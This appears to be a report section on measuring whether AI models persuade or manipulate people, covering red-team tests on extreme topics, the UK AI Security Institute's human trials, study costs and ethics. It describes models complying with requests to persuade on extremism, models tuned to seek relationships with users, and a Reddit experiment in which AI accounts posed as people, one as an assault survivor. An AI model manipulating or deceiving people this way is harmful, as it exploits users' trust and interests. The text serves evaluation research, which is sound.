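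Outside groups often test only the model's side of the conversation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. However, outside testers hired by Google sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism and harm to democracy and found few overtly harmful responses. Both results could be right, because the two teams used different prompts and criteria, but neither shows whether the model would have changed anyone's mind.

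The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has put much more effort into experiments on people. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) lists five ways to evaluate influence, in rising order of complexity and cost. Evaluators can check whether a model refuses to influence users, run simulated conversations, have experts attack the model, monitor real usage, or conduct randomised trials with people. Gausen calls randomised trials the gold standard for measuring effects on people, because susceptibility varies between people and influence can build up over time.

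The institute's trials have included nearly 100,000 participants. About 77,000 took part in a study of persuasion, 16,000 played games in which they had an incentive to keep information from an AI, and 3,500 talked with AI companions over a month. In the companion study, researchers could measure the effect of relationship-seeking behaviour because they controlled it. They adjusted the models internally to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, then assigned people to different versions.

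Over time, people in that study sought out the AI more but enjoyed it less. A single rating taken right after one conversation could not have shown this. The pattern is also closer to a decision against the target's own interests than most results from short experiments.

### Cost and speed

At an assumed $12 an hour, a 40-minute session costs $8 per person, or about $37,000 for 4,680 people before fees and bonuses. A large developer can easily afford that. Time is a bigger obstacle. Ethics review, recruitment and a follow-up survey can take months, and a developer may produce many versions of a model before releasing one.

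Text coding is fast once the judge is ready, but preparing the judge also takes work. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations to check a judge for one subject, public policy.

A sensible compromise is to code simulated conversations for every version and run the full human study before a major release. Google's framework is similar, with a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release and lighter checks on later versions. Developers should also repeat the human study on a fixed schedule, not only when manipulative cues rise, because a later version could manipulate people in ways the codebook doesn't cover while its cue rate stays flat or even falls.

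### Limits on deceiving and harming participants

The hidden-aim arm deceives people by design. Researchers can get participants' general consent in advance, keep the stakes low, and correct every false claim afterwards. They can also limit how many people they deceive by planning interim checks and stopping early if the answer is clear, provided they use a stricter statistical standard at each check.

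Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users without their consent. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months in a community where people invite others to change their views. One account posed as a survivor of sexual assault. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data.

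The design had scientific advantages. People didn't know they were in a study, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour to please the researchers, and they normally marked comments that had changed their minds as part of using the site. But they had no chance to refuse, and some were discussing painful subjects with a commenter whose matching life story was invented.

Some experiments are hard to justify even with consent. King writes that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test manipulation ethically when the conversation concerns deeply held beliefs. Researchers may also need to exclude people who are in distress or under heavy financial pressure, since a misleading adviser could do them lasting damage. If those people are easier to manipulate than the average volunteer, an experiment that excludes them will underestimate the danger to them.
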